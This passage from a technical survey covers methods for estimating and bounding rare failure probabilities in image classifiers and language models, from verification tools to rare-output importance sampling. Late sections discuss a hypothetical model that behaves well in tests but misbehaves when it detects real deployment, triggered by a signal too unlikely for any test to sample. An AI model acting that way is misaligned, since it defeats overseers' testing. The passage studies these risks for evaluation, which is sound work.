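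The reply deals with the rounding example, but only if the designer knows which part of the network hides the gradients. Goodfellow had already accepted that this case might be manageable. The reply offers no way to detect masking that nobody suspects, and the score is still an estimate.

Researchers still use CLEVER as an estimate. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) includes it as a built-in metric, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes it among the estimation methods, and *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) relates a new metric to it. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, describes CLEVER as scalable and often tight in practice but without formal certificates. The review contrasts it with LipSDP and LipMIP, two optimisation methods that give much stronger guarantees but need far more computation.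 Even an exact value of L would give only a safe distance, which has all the limitations of distance as a measure of accidental failure. Researchers now also use extreme-value theory to forecast rare failures of language models.

### Two proposed repairs

Scher and Trügler suggest two ways to get more out of nearby failures, but they tested neither.

One proposal is to use the n closest failures, instead of only the closest, as a guide to the directions that matter. Taken literally, this adds little, because the n closest failures all lie close to the first one. The search has to exclude the area it has already covered, as Bai and colleagues do when they look for dominating points. They use those points to guide importance sampling, and their tests are the closest thing to a trial of this proposal.

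The other approach is to compare the gradient at the input with the most likely direction of the noise, and to rate the prediction as less robust if the two are similar. This discards too much information. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 in its main direction and 0.9 in a perpendicular one, and the boundary is 3 units away. P is 0.135% if the gradient points in the main direction and 0.043% if it points in the perpendicular one. The comparison would give these two cases the lowest and highest possible robustness ratings, although P differs only by a factor of about three.

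A better estimate divides the lead g by the square root of the noise variance along the gradient, ∇gᵀΣ∇g. When the noise is equal in all directions, this is the Taylor estimator that Han and colleagues tested. The estimate handles the direction of the noise correctly but still assumes a flat boundary. Scher and Trügler themselves describe the gradient comparison as closer to an extension of adversarial robustness than to a solution.

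### Comparing whole models

A developer may only want to know which of several models is most robust on average. For PRBench, a benchmark published in November 2025, Zhang and colleagues trained 229 image models across seven datasets and ten architectures, from small convolutional networks to large vision transformers. They list 13 training methods. Some use randomly disturbed images, others use images altered by an attack, and a hybrid called AT-PR uses attacks to find large regions of failures.

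They measured accuracy on clean images, accuracy under four attacks, robustness to random noise, the gap between training and test results, and training time. For noise, they reported the average robustness and the share of images whose robustness exceeds a threshold such as 99%. Each image received 100 random disturbances, which is enough to estimate the average over thousands of images but too few for the 99% threshold, because an image with a 2% failure probability would still pass about 40% of the time.

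In the earlier ResNet-18 results, training against attacks clearly reduced failures under random noise. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* offers some theory for such a link through a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, which relates the loss on successful adversarial examples to the probability of failure. Training on noise made ResNet-18 more robust to noise but left its accuracy under the strongest attack at zero, compared with 45% to 49% for the six attack-based methods.

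Zhang and colleagues suggest cautiously that separate training for random noise may have little practical value. But their robustness figures leave out images that the model misclassifies without noise, and training against attacks increases the number of those. Multiplying robustness by clean accuracy gives the share of all cases in which ResNet-18 was right both before and after uniform noise:

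| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robustness at radius 0.12 | Right before and after, radius 0.03 | Right before and after, radius 0.12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 47.1% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 70.5% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | 85.3% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| Attacks (PGD) | 83.8% | 94.9% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Hybrid (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 95.5% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

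At the smaller radius, ordinary training beats adversarial training by nine percentage points. At the larger radius, training on Gaussian noise does as well as PGD, the standard form of adversarial training. A developer who expects mild noise and no attackers would therefore lose accuracy by choosing the model that performs best against attacks.

Attack results are even less useful for choosing among attack-trained models. For the six attack-based methods and the hybrid on ResNet-18, the rank correlation between accuracy under the strongest attack and robustness to uniform noise at radius 0.12 is −0.68, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Dividing attack accuracy by clean accuracy, so that both measures cover only correctly classified images, lowers the correlation to −0.86. Some of the noise results differ by only 0.01 percentage points, so their exact order means little, but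 attack accuracy is clearly no guide to noise robustness. Among five attack-trained versions of a small vision transformer, the one with the highest accuracy under the strongest attack was the least robust to noise.

Accuracy under attack hardly distinguishes between models that weren't trained to resist attacks. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and a large vision transformer both scored zero under the strongest attack, but their robustness to uniform noise at radius 0.12 was 47% for the ResNet-18 and 88% for the transformer.

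Measured distances can also make a model look more robust to noise than it is. In the tests by Ford and colleagues, attack training mainly increased the distance to the nearest failure, while noise training mainly increased the amount of noise the model could tolerate. The attack-trained model departed furthest from the flat-boundary formula. Its failures were farther away than its error rate in noise implied, so using the formula to convert distance into a probability would underestimate that error rate.

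A high score against attacks is thus some evidence of robustness to small random disturbances, but a low score is almost no evidence either way. A developer has little reason to use a stand-in for average robustness at these noise levels, because it can be measured directly. Testing a hundred random draws for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images requires a million model runs, which take little more than a minute at the batched ResNet-18 speed given earlier.

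## Bounding the failure probability instead of estimating it

A release rule usually sets a limit on the failure probability P, such as 10⁻⁴. The assessor has to show that P is below the limit, but does not need an accurate value for it. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness* (Awadid and Robert) describes a testing process from the French research programme Confiance.ai. Engineers state the largest tolerable deviation in the model's behaviour at a given intensity of perturbation, and the model passes if the measured deviation is no larger than that.

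Comparing an estimate directly with a limit ignores sampling error. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁴, the true failure probability P is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and the assessor draws 30,000 disturbances. The estimate meets the limit if the model fails on three or fewer draws, which happens 34% of the time. If the assessor instead requires a 95% upper confidence bound on P below 10⁻⁴, the model passes only if it fails on no draws, which happens 1% of the time.

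An upper bound can be far above P and still be useful. If P is 10⁻⁷, a proof that it is below 5 × 10⁻⁵ is enough to release the model. But an upper bound above the limit doesn't show whether P exceeds the limit, because the bound may be loose. To reject the model, the assessor needs a lower bound above the limit.

### Certainty and confidence

Some bounds on the failure probability are calculated from the network's weights without sampling. They are certain to hold for the assumed perturbation distribution and, unlike splitting and importance sampling, cannot miss a failure region. Other bounds rely on random samples, such as the bound calculated when none of the sampled inputs causes a failure. At 99.9% confidence, a sampling-based procedure gives a false bound in at most one of every thousand runs on average.

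In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) call the two kinds of algorithm "sound" and "probably sound". They prefer sound algorithms for high-risk applications such as medicine and autonomous driving because the results are certain, but these algorithms take far more computation.

### From linear bounds to a probability

Verification tools such as CROWN enclose a network's output between two linear functions of the input. They start with single neurons. Suppose that for every disturbance inside a given box, the input z of a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 3. The unit's output is then never above the line 0.75(z + 1) and never below the line z. Combining such lines through all the layers gives two linear functions that enclose g, the predicted class's lead over another class t:

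g_L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ g_U(x) for every x in the box.

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, turn these functions into bounds on a probability. Class t can overtake only where g is at or below zero, and g_L is at or below zero there too. If a is the gradient of g_L and the noise is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, then

Pr(class t overtakes) ≤ Φ( −g_L(x) / √(aᵀΣa) ).

This is the flat-boundary formula, with the flat surface placed so that all of class t's failures lie beyond it. Using g_U instead gives a lower bound. Summing the upper bounds over all the wrong classes gives an upper bound on P.

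For independent noise that is symmetric and never exceeds ε in any pixel, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the failure probability by exp(−g_L(x)²/(2ε²‖a‖²)) if g_L(x) is positive. If all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit matter equally, an attacker can lower g_L by 28ε‖a‖, but random noise lowers it by more than 4.3ε‖a‖ with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. If g_L stayed the same as ε grew, a network could therefore tolerate random noise with 6.5 times the worst-case radius at that failure probability.

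The measured gains were much smaller, because a larger box widens the range of every neuron's input and the linear bounds then fit less closely. For an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, allowing a failure probability of 0.01% raised the certified radius from 0.032 to 0.056. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the radius rose from 0.00189 to 0.00209, which is about half of one brightness step in an ordinary image. Allowing a 95% failure probability would have raised the MNIST radius only to 0.058, so the loose linear bounds limit the result far more than the noise does.

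The linear bounds hold only inside the box, and Gaussian noise always has some chance of falling outside it. Weng and colleagues use a three-sigma rule, which caps the noise's standard deviation in each pixel at a third of the radius. At that cap, each pixel stays inside the box 99.7% of the time, but all 784 independent pixels stay inside together on only 12% of draws. The Gaussian results are therefore not strict guarantees. An assessor can correct this by adding the probability of leaving the box to the upper bound on P. To keep that addition below 10⁻⁵, the box has to extend about 5.7σ in each direction, which loosens the linear bounds.

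### Splitting the problem into easier parts

If the bounds are too loose, a verifier can divide the problem into parts, for example by splitting the input space into boxes, then bound each part separately and add up the results. This is called *branch and bound*. Boetius and colleagues' algorithm, PV, took 21 seconds on average on one set of robustness problems for ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, while an earlier method took 33 minutes.

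Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the boxes more carefully:

1. Start with one box that contains more than 99.999% of the Gaussian noise, and mark it undecided.
2. Take the undecided box with the highest probability and run the network on random points in it. If some outputs are safe and others unsafe, favour points whose outputs lie near the safety boundary.
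3. Fit a regression tree to these points. Its leaves divide the box into smaller boxes that follow the boundary.
4. Use CROWN to label each small box safe, unsafe or undecided.
5. Repeat until the undecided boxes have little probability left.

P is at least the total probability of the unsafe boxes and at most one minus the total probability of the safe boxes. The random points only decide where to cut, so an unlucky sample makes the bounds looser but never false. Noise outside the starting box counts as undecided.

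On nine ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, the gap between the upper and lower bounds ranged from 0.015 to 0.076. Each network took between 47 seconds and about six and a half minutes with parallel computation. Ordinary branch and bound, which halves the longest side of each box, did not finish any of them within two hours. On rocket-landing controllers with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.65. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method suffers from the curse of dimensionality in the worst case.

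The tightest of these results shows that P is at most 1.5%, which is far from a limit of 10⁻⁴. Observing no failures in 600 random draws would give the same 1.5% limit at 99.99% confidence, and would take a fraction of a second on a network this small.

### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on the network's ReLU units instead of the input space. In the earlier example, the unit's output is 0 if z is negative and z otherwise, so treating the two cases separately removes the gap between the lines. Each case becomes a set of linear inequalities on the input, and the verifier bounds the probability that they all hold. It then splits the case with the widest gap between its probability bounds. Once no undecided units remain, the network is linear in every case and the bounds meet. This always happens eventually, but 50 undecided units can produce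 about 10¹⁵ cases.

Wang and Tsiotras gave each method two minutes per problem to decide whether a prediction withstands noise with probability at least 95%. The table shows the share of problems decided, using the better of two versions of BaB-prob:

| Network | Inputs | PROVEN | PV (splits inputs) | BaB-prob (splits neurons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |
| SafeNLP, fully connected | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99.8% |
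| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 256 | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| MNIST, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 | 3,072 | 50% | 43% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 3% | 0% | 33% |
| CIFAR-100, medium-sized networks | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 57% |

Splitting inputs works best when there are only a few, while splitting neurons can handle thousands of inputs if the network is fairly small. Larger CIFAR-100 networks did not fit in GPU memory.

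The noise in these tests was extremely weak. For the CIFAR-10 networks, 99.7% of noise samples fell within a ball of radius 0.01. In 3,072 dimensions, that is a standard deviation of about 0.0002 per input value, or a twentieth of one brightness step. Each image problem also involved only one wrong class, chosen at random.

In practice, BaB-prob's results are not certain, because calculating the probability of each case exactly takes too long. Wang and Tsiotras instead estimate each probability from 100,000 random draws, and more than 99.5% of their results reached a confidence above 99.99%. But 180 plain random draws without a failure would also show, with 99.99% confidence, that robustness is above 95%. Neuron splitting must calculate these probabilities exactly or bound them to offer something that plain sampling cannot.

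Most of these methods assume Gaussian noise or independent errors. *Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) extends proved bounds to inputs whose distributions are only partly known. It takes ranges for each input's probabilities and for the dependence between inputs, and calculates the lowest and highest probability each cell of the input space could have. The resulting bounds hold for every distribution consistent with those ranges, whereas the search by Wang and colleagues can miss the worst one. The 2026 paper calls quantitative verification "comparatively underdeveloped" next to methods that only decide whether any failure exists.

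### Why exact counting is hard

If an input has finitely many possible disturbances, all equally likely, the failure probability P is the number that cause failure divided by the total. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the failures is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The proof uses logical formulas made of clauses with three yes-or-no conditions each. For any such formula, one can build a network whose failing inputs correspond one-to-one with the formula's solutions. A fast algorithm for counting a network's failing inputs exactly would therefore also count the solutions of any such formula, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

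How hard it is to approximate the failure probability P depends on the kind of error allowed. Plain sampling quickly finds P to within 0.01. But an algorithm guaranteed to find P to within a factor of two, however small P is, would have to distinguish zero failures from one, which has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ when there are 100 yes-or-no inputs. Deciding whether any failure exists is NP-complete in general.

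These results concern the hardest networks anyone could construct. Boetius and colleagues point out that the results do not determine which problems can be solved in practice.

### Randomized smoothing

The best-known bounds that hold with stated confidence come from randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues that returns the most common answer over many noisy copies of an input. Let p be the probability that the original network gives class c under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier returns c for every input within a distance of

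R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

The formula comes from the flat-boundary case. When the input moves by a distance r, the probability of class c falls most if the class boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. If c starts with probability p, the boundary is at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from the input, and the move shortens that distance by r. The probability of c drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which equals one half when r = R.

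The exact value of p is unknown, so the assessor uses a lower bound computed from random samples. If all 100,000 noisy copies agree, the bound for a run without failures puts p above 1 − 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ with 99.9% confidence. Since Φ⁻¹ of this number is about 3.8, the certified radius is at most about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is. Testing 10 million copies would raise this limit only to 4.8σ. If 1% of 100,000 copies disagree, the radius is 2.3σ.

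The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which averages over the noise. The original network may still fail at a tiny distance from the input. To benefit from the certificate, a developer has to deploy the smoothed classifier and run the network on many noisy copies of each input.

If the original network gives the same prediction on all of the same 100,000 draws as on the clean input, its failure probability under this noise is below 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ with 99.9% confidence, which satisfies a release rule of 10⁻⁴. The smoothing argument extends this bound to nearby inputs. Shifting the photograph by a distance σ in any direction raises the bound to at most Φ(1 − 3.8), or about 0.25%.

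A radius of 3.8σ is small compared with the noise, which has a typical length of 55σ for a CIFAR-10 image. The certificate covers small disturbances that an attacker chooses, and p alone is enough to calculate its radius. It would not cover the smoothed classifier's response to one more draw of the same noise.

### Probably approximately global robustness

The bounds so far apply to one input at a time. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri et al., 2025) addresses the whole model. No useful classifier can be robust at every possible input, because it would have to predict the same class everywhere. The paper therefore considers the robustness of confident predictions, where a change of class requires a larger change in the output.

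For each input, the method records the softmax confidence of the prediction and the distance to the nearest failure. Every input thus becomes a point in a plane, whether it has four values or 150,528. For a chosen confidence κ and distance ρ, an input is a counterexample if its confidence is at least κ but its nearest failure is closer than ρ. For any choice of κ and ρ, the counterexamples are the points in a corner-shaped region of the plane.

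The assessor would like to choose κ and ρ after seeing the data. A sample that allows this is called an *ε-net*. It contains at least one point from every corner region whose probability is ε or more, so any region without a sampled point has a probability below ε. A random sample of s inputs is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ if

s ≥ (2/(ε ln 2)) · [ ln(1/δ) + D ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8)) ].

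D is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points from which the regions can pick out every possible subset. It is 2 for corner regions in a plane. Neither the number of input dimensions nor the size of the network appears in the bound.

The proof uses a hypothetical second sample of the same size. If the first sample misses a region of probability ε, the second one probably hits it at least εs/2 times. But if we pool the two samples and split them into halves at random, all those hits land in the second half with probability at most 2^(−εs/2). Corner regions can select at most (2s)² different subsets of the pooled points, so the chance that this happens for at least one region is at most (2s)² · 2^(−εs/2). Making this smaller than δ, with a small correction for the chance that the second sample hits the region fewer than εs/2 times, gives the formula.

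For ε = δ = 0.01, the sample needs about 6,800 inputs. If the assessor fixes κ and ρ in advance, there is only one region to consider, and about 460 inputs without a counterexample are enough, because 0.99⁴⁶⁰ is just below 0.01. Choosing κ and ρ afterwards therefore takes about 15 times as many inputs.

A failure probability below ε may be a weak guarantee if confident predictions are rare. Blohm and colleagues therefore also use the sample to find confidence levels that at least a fraction p_min of inputs reach. Among inputs at or above such a level, the fraction of counterexamples is below ε/p_min. They split δ between the two statements, which raises the sample size in the example to about 7,000. With p_min = 0.1, at most 10% of confident inputs would be counterexamples.

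The resulting curve gives, for each confidence level, the smallest distance to a failure among all sampled inputs at or above that level. An engineer can use a new input's confidence to read off how far away its nearest failure should be. The curve is a step function, and the probability that a new input falls below it is less than ε times the number of steps.

### Tests on 40 networks

Blohm and colleagues trained 40 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, half of them normally and half to resist attacks. The architectures ranged from 39,000 parameters to 9.5 million (a VGG11). They measured the distance to the nearest failure with either an attack (PGD) or auto_LiRPA, a tool that calculates linear bounds. With the attack, they set ε = 10⁻⁴ and used 989,534 inputs per run. The linear bounds took more computation, so they relaxed ε to 0.0025 and used 31,635 inputs.

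In 211 of 230 runs, the curve was consistent with its guarantee on 10,000 test images. Blohm and colleagues trace many of the 19 violations to particular portions of the validation data. Without those portions, 5 of 180 runs (2.8%) had violations, compared with the 1% that δ allows. In one of the worst runs, on a VGG11 trained against attacks, only seven test images fell below the curve. The curves also clearly separated ordinary networks from those trained against attacks.

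Blohm and colleagues produced their samples by adding Gaussian noise to validation images rather than drawing new inputs. They had only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images per network, so each original appeared about 99 times. If one input in 10,000 is of an unusual kind, a set of 10,000 originals has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, however many noisy copies the assessor makes. The formula's ε of 10⁻⁴ is therefore too optimistic for new photographs.

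They also derive how the guarantee weakens if the sample comes from a slightly different distribution. Let Λ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The limit on the share of counterexamples then rises from ε/p_min to

(ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ).

With their settings of ε = 10⁻⁴ and p_min = 0.01, the original limit is 1%. A Λ of just 0.005 raises the limit above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

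### The cost of checking each sample

The formula limits how many inputs the assessor has to check, but each check requires the distance to the nearest failure, which is harder to compute for high-dimensional inputs and large networks. Finding this distance exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Blohm and colleagues left the exact verifier Marabou out of their main experiments because it needed too much computation. Even with auto_LiRPA, a run on a network with 1.7 million parameters took about four hours.

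Linear bounds can underestimate the distance to the nearest failure but never overestimate it, so a certificate based on them is conservative. An attack gives only an upper bound on that distance. If the distances come from an attack, the ε-net argument proves only that the same attack would rarely find a closer failure on new inputs. Closer failures could still be common, and a stronger attack could show that the distances were too long without contradicting the theorem.

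Repeating an attack a million times is also slow. With up to 500 gradient steps per CIFAR-10 image, a run can take 5 × 10⁸ gradient computations. Each run on the adversarially trained VGG11 networks took about five hours.

### What each guarantee covers

| Method | Model covered | What it bounds | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling without failures | original | P for one input, or the average P | stated confidence |
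| PROVEN with bounded noise | original | probability that one wrong class overtakes | certain |
| Splitting inputs | original, with few inputs | probability of violating a property | certain |
| Splitting neurons, as tested | original | probability that one wrong class overtakes | usually above 99.99% confidence |
| Randomized smoothing | smoothed | distance within which no disturbance changes the prediction | 99.9% confidence |
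| ε-net with linear bounds | original | share of confident inputs with a failure nearby | stated confidence |
| ε-net with an attack | original | share of confident inputs where that attack finds a failure nearby | stated confidence |

None of these puts a limit on the share of inputs whose failure probability is too high, which a release rule for a whole product may require. But Blohm and colleagues' theorem does not depend on how the assessor measures robustness, so plain sampling can replace the distance check. The assessor runs the model on 30,000 noisy copies of each sampled input and records whether it fails on any of them. An input with P above 10⁻⁴ has at least a 95% chance of producing a failure. So if fewer than 1% of all inputs would produce a failure in this test, at most 1.05% can have a P above 10⁻⁴.

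Blohm and colleagues did not try this, but the computation is manageable. For 460 inputs and a single condition fixed in advance, it takes 14 million model runs, or about 16 minutes at the batched ResNet-18 speed given earlier. Using 6,800 inputs lets the assessor choose the confidence level afterwards and takes about four hours.

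## Estimating rare failures of language models

Language model failures can also be too rare to measure by plain sampling, but the noise distributions that suit images don't apply to text. A prompt is a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so it can't be shifted by 0.1σ towards a boundary. Replacing one token can leave the meaning intact or reverse it, as when "now" becomes "not". Text also has no natural noise scale, and no equivalent of photographing a test card many times to measure σ.

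Language models also usually produce random outputs, whereas an image classifier gives the same label whenever it receives the same image. A language model draws each token at random from probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and harmful advice on the next. A setting called *temperature* controls this randomness, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the token with the highest logit.

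The hardest part of estimating rare failures is specifying the distribution of future prompts. It depends on what users, including attackers who adapt to the model, will ask, and nobody can write it down. Researchers instead use past prompts, prompts from another model, or an artificial distribution with a known formula.

### One prompt or many

Let p(x) be the probability that the model's output for prompt x is a failure. The overall failure probability is the average of p(x) over the prompt distribution. Two models with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose both average 0.1%, but the first always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the others, while the second has p(x) = 0.1% for every prompt. If a user draws one prompt at random from the distribution and submits it 1,000 times, the chance of at least one failure is 63% with the second model but still 0.1% with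 the first.

Small values of p(x) also add up over many prompts. If a model receives a million prompts a day, each with p(x) = 10⁻⁶, it will fail once a day on average. An assessor may need to estimate the average of p(x), its value for one prompt, or its largest value among future prompts. Each of these requires a different method.

### A rare token from a small transformer

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC remove the randomness in the outputs and specify the prompt distribution exactly. They run three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, at temperature 0. The failure is that a chosen target token t, out of a vocabulary of 48,262, gets the highest logit. With M_i(x) as the logit of token i, the margin function is

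s(x) = M_t(x) − max over i ≠ t of M_i(x).

The eight prompt distributions tested include random hexadecimal characters, English words and fragments of Python code. Each distribution draws every token independently, so a prompt's probability is the product of its tokens' known probabilities.

The reference estimates come from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution. The targets are up to 256 tokens per model and distribution, all with reference probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The estimates are very accurate near 10⁻⁵, but near 10⁻⁹ a token appears only about four times, so the relative error is nearly 50%.

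Each estimation method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs. With that many plain random samples, the chance of seeing a token with probability 10⁻⁷ even once is less than 1%.

### Two importance samplers

The first method, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), changes the token probabilities one position at a time:

1. Draw 256 prompts, at first from the original distribution.
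2. For each position and each possible token, use the gradient to estimate how much that token would raise the target's logit. Average the results over the batch and combine them with those from earlier batches to get a score s_i(v) for token v at position i.
3. Draw the next batch from q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v)·exp(s_i(v)/T), where p_i is the original distribution and T controls how far q departs from it.
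4. Give each prompt that produces the target the weight p(x)/q(x), and every other prompt zero.
5. Repeat for 256 batches and average the weights.

ITGIS still draws each token independently. If the target appears only when the last two tokens are the same, no token is useful on its own, so the scores don't capture the pattern.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) handles such interactions by scoring the whole prompt. It samples from

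q(x) = p(x)·exp(M_t(x)/T) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A Markov chain picks a random position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the new prompt. Wu and Hilton run 32 chains and discard the first third of the steps.

The weights p/q depend on the normalizing constant Z, which Wu and Hilton estimate from the same samples. The expected value of exp(−M_t(x)/T) under q is 1/Z, because this factor cancels the exponential in q and p(x) sums to 1. The sample average can be unstable because its largest terms come from prompts with low logits, which q seldom produces. However, Wu and Hilton report that most of the error comes from other steps.

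### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods run the model on ordinary prompts, fit a distribution to its *activations* (the values computed inside the network) or its logits, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. Neither method needs to find a prompt that produces the target.

Gaussian Logit Difference treats the margin s as Gaussian. If s has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the estimate is Φ(μ/σ), the same formula as for a flat boundary. Wu and Hilton use a slightly different curve with four adjustable constants.

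Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the 512 activations from which the model computes its logits. It rescales them to be uncorrelated with equal variance, then finds the shortest vector that produces the target, which corresponds to the design point in the first-order reliability method. Each sampled activation vector is split into a part a along this direction and a remainder b. If a and b are independent, any a can be combined with any b, so 65,536 samples give 4.3 billion combinations. QLD estimates the target's probability as the share of these combinations that produce it. Sorting the values of a allows QLD to count those combinations without checking every pair.

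The gain depends on how evenly a and b contribute. If the target depends only on a, the combinations add nothing. If a and b are standard normal and only their sum matters, about P^(−1/2) samples are enough to find the event. At P = 10⁻⁸, that is 10,000 samples instead of 100 million.

### Why importance sampling did better

Wu and Hilton score an estimate P̂ of the true value P with the *Itakura–Saito loss*, P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The table shows the average loss over the eight distributions. The "constant" column shows the loss from using the same best guess for every token in a distribution, which represents plain sampling.

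| Model | Constant | Gaussian difference | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both importance samplers had lower average losses than QLD on every model. MHIS overtook ITGIS on the larger models, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in those models. The ranking varied between distributions, and QLD did better than MHIS for Spanish text on the four-layer model.

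QLD's weakness is that it assumes a and b are independent. Uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other, in which case some combinations of a and b would never occur in the model. With many more samples, QLD's loss fell but levelled off above that of the importance samplers. More samples would have removed the error from an uneven split between a and b, so the remaining error must come mainly from the independence assumption. The importance samplers don't need this assumption because they run the model on actual prompts.

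Even the best results were rough. Wu and Hilton also report the squared error of the logarithm, which corresponds to a typical error of a factor of about five for MHIS on the four-layer model and about 14 for the constant guess.

### Scores that depend on known answers

The methods often returned an estimate of zero, for which the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed each method's estimates with a fitted curve, aP̂ᶜ + b, before scoring them. Fitting a, b and c requires the reference estimates, which an assessor would not have in practice.

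*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this correction. The importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no prompt that produced them. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the tokens' probabilities, most severely for the rarest ones.

Their scoring rule stays finite at zero and has an adjustable penalty for underestimates. For an estimate P̂ of a true value P, it is

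∫ from P to P̂ of (t − P)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

where ε is a tiny constant. With ε = 0, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, an estimate that is m times too high and one that is m times too low have the same loss, proportional to 2√m + 2/√m − 4.

Parulekar and Liu also apply multilevel splitting to the activations instead of the text. Activations vary continuously, so a Markov chain can change them in small steps. The chain needs a probability distribution over activations, and they fit one with heavier tails than a Gaussian. At α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD did better than splitting because QLD's errors were mostly overestimates.

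An assessor who worries more about missing a failure than about raising a false alarm might therefore prefer QLD, even though its estimates are more biased. Splitting is also biased, because the fitted distribution differs from the true distribution of activations. Some of its estimates for hexadecimal prompts were far too low. Parulekar and Liu attribute these errors to the fitted tails, which longer chains would not correct. Splitting's final samples may also be activations that no prompt can produce.

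### The case for reading the model's internals

Importance sampling has to find failures before it can estimate their probability. Wu and Hilton give an example where this is infeasible, a model that computes SHA-256, which is a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone who knows what the model computes can estimate the probability of that output as 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

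The same difficulty could arise with a model that behaves well in tests but harmfully when it detects that it is in real use. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* proposes using a prompt distribution that gives at least a tiny probability to every input the model might receive in use. An estimator that uses the model's activations might then detect the danger without anyone finding the trigger. Developers could also train the model to lower the estimate. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because the model is trained on the failures that the search has found.

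The evidence for this approach is still limited. ARC acknowledges that its tests cover only inputs with independent tokens and outputs of a single token, which a filter could easily block. More advanced samplers might also have increased importance sampling's lead.

A former ARC researcher doubts that the general problem can be solved, partly because the failure probability can depend on correlations in the prompts people write, and the model's weights may contain no information about those correlations. Suppose a model fails only if a prompt has three unusual properties at once, and each appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the failure probability is 8 × 10⁻¹². If 1% of the prompts with the first property also have the other two, it is 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 250,000 times higher.

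Long outputs are another obstacle. The critic imagines giving a chatbot ten random dictionary words and asking how likely it is to write a response of at least 100 words that ends in a particular threat. Countless different texts could lead to that ending, and if the chatbot can search the web, the answer also depends on what it finds there. Finally, a hostile model could misbehave only after seeing a signal that is astronomically unlikely under any test distribution, such as the factors of a number too large for present computers to factorise, so even a correct estimate of the risk would be too small to raise concern.

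ARC answers that an estimator needs only as much information about these probabilities as the model contains. The critic thinks that standard has no clear meaning. The objection about prompts seems the most serious for an assessor who wants to estimate how often a model fails in use, because better analysis of the network cannot supply missing facts about its users. The objection about long outputs remains unresolved, since Parulekar and Liu also predict single tokens and the mechanistic methods described earlier apply to random networks.

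### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how the largest p(x) grows with the number of prompts. They call p(x), the probability that prompt x produces a failure, the *elicitation probability*. Even if none of 1,000 test prompts produces a failure on a single run, their elicitation probabilities differ, and the largest ones indicate how high the probabilities in a larger set might be.

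The method assumes that test prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution:

1. Measure p(x) for each test prompt and convert it to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)), which rises with p(x).
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, record the share S of test prompts that score at least as high.
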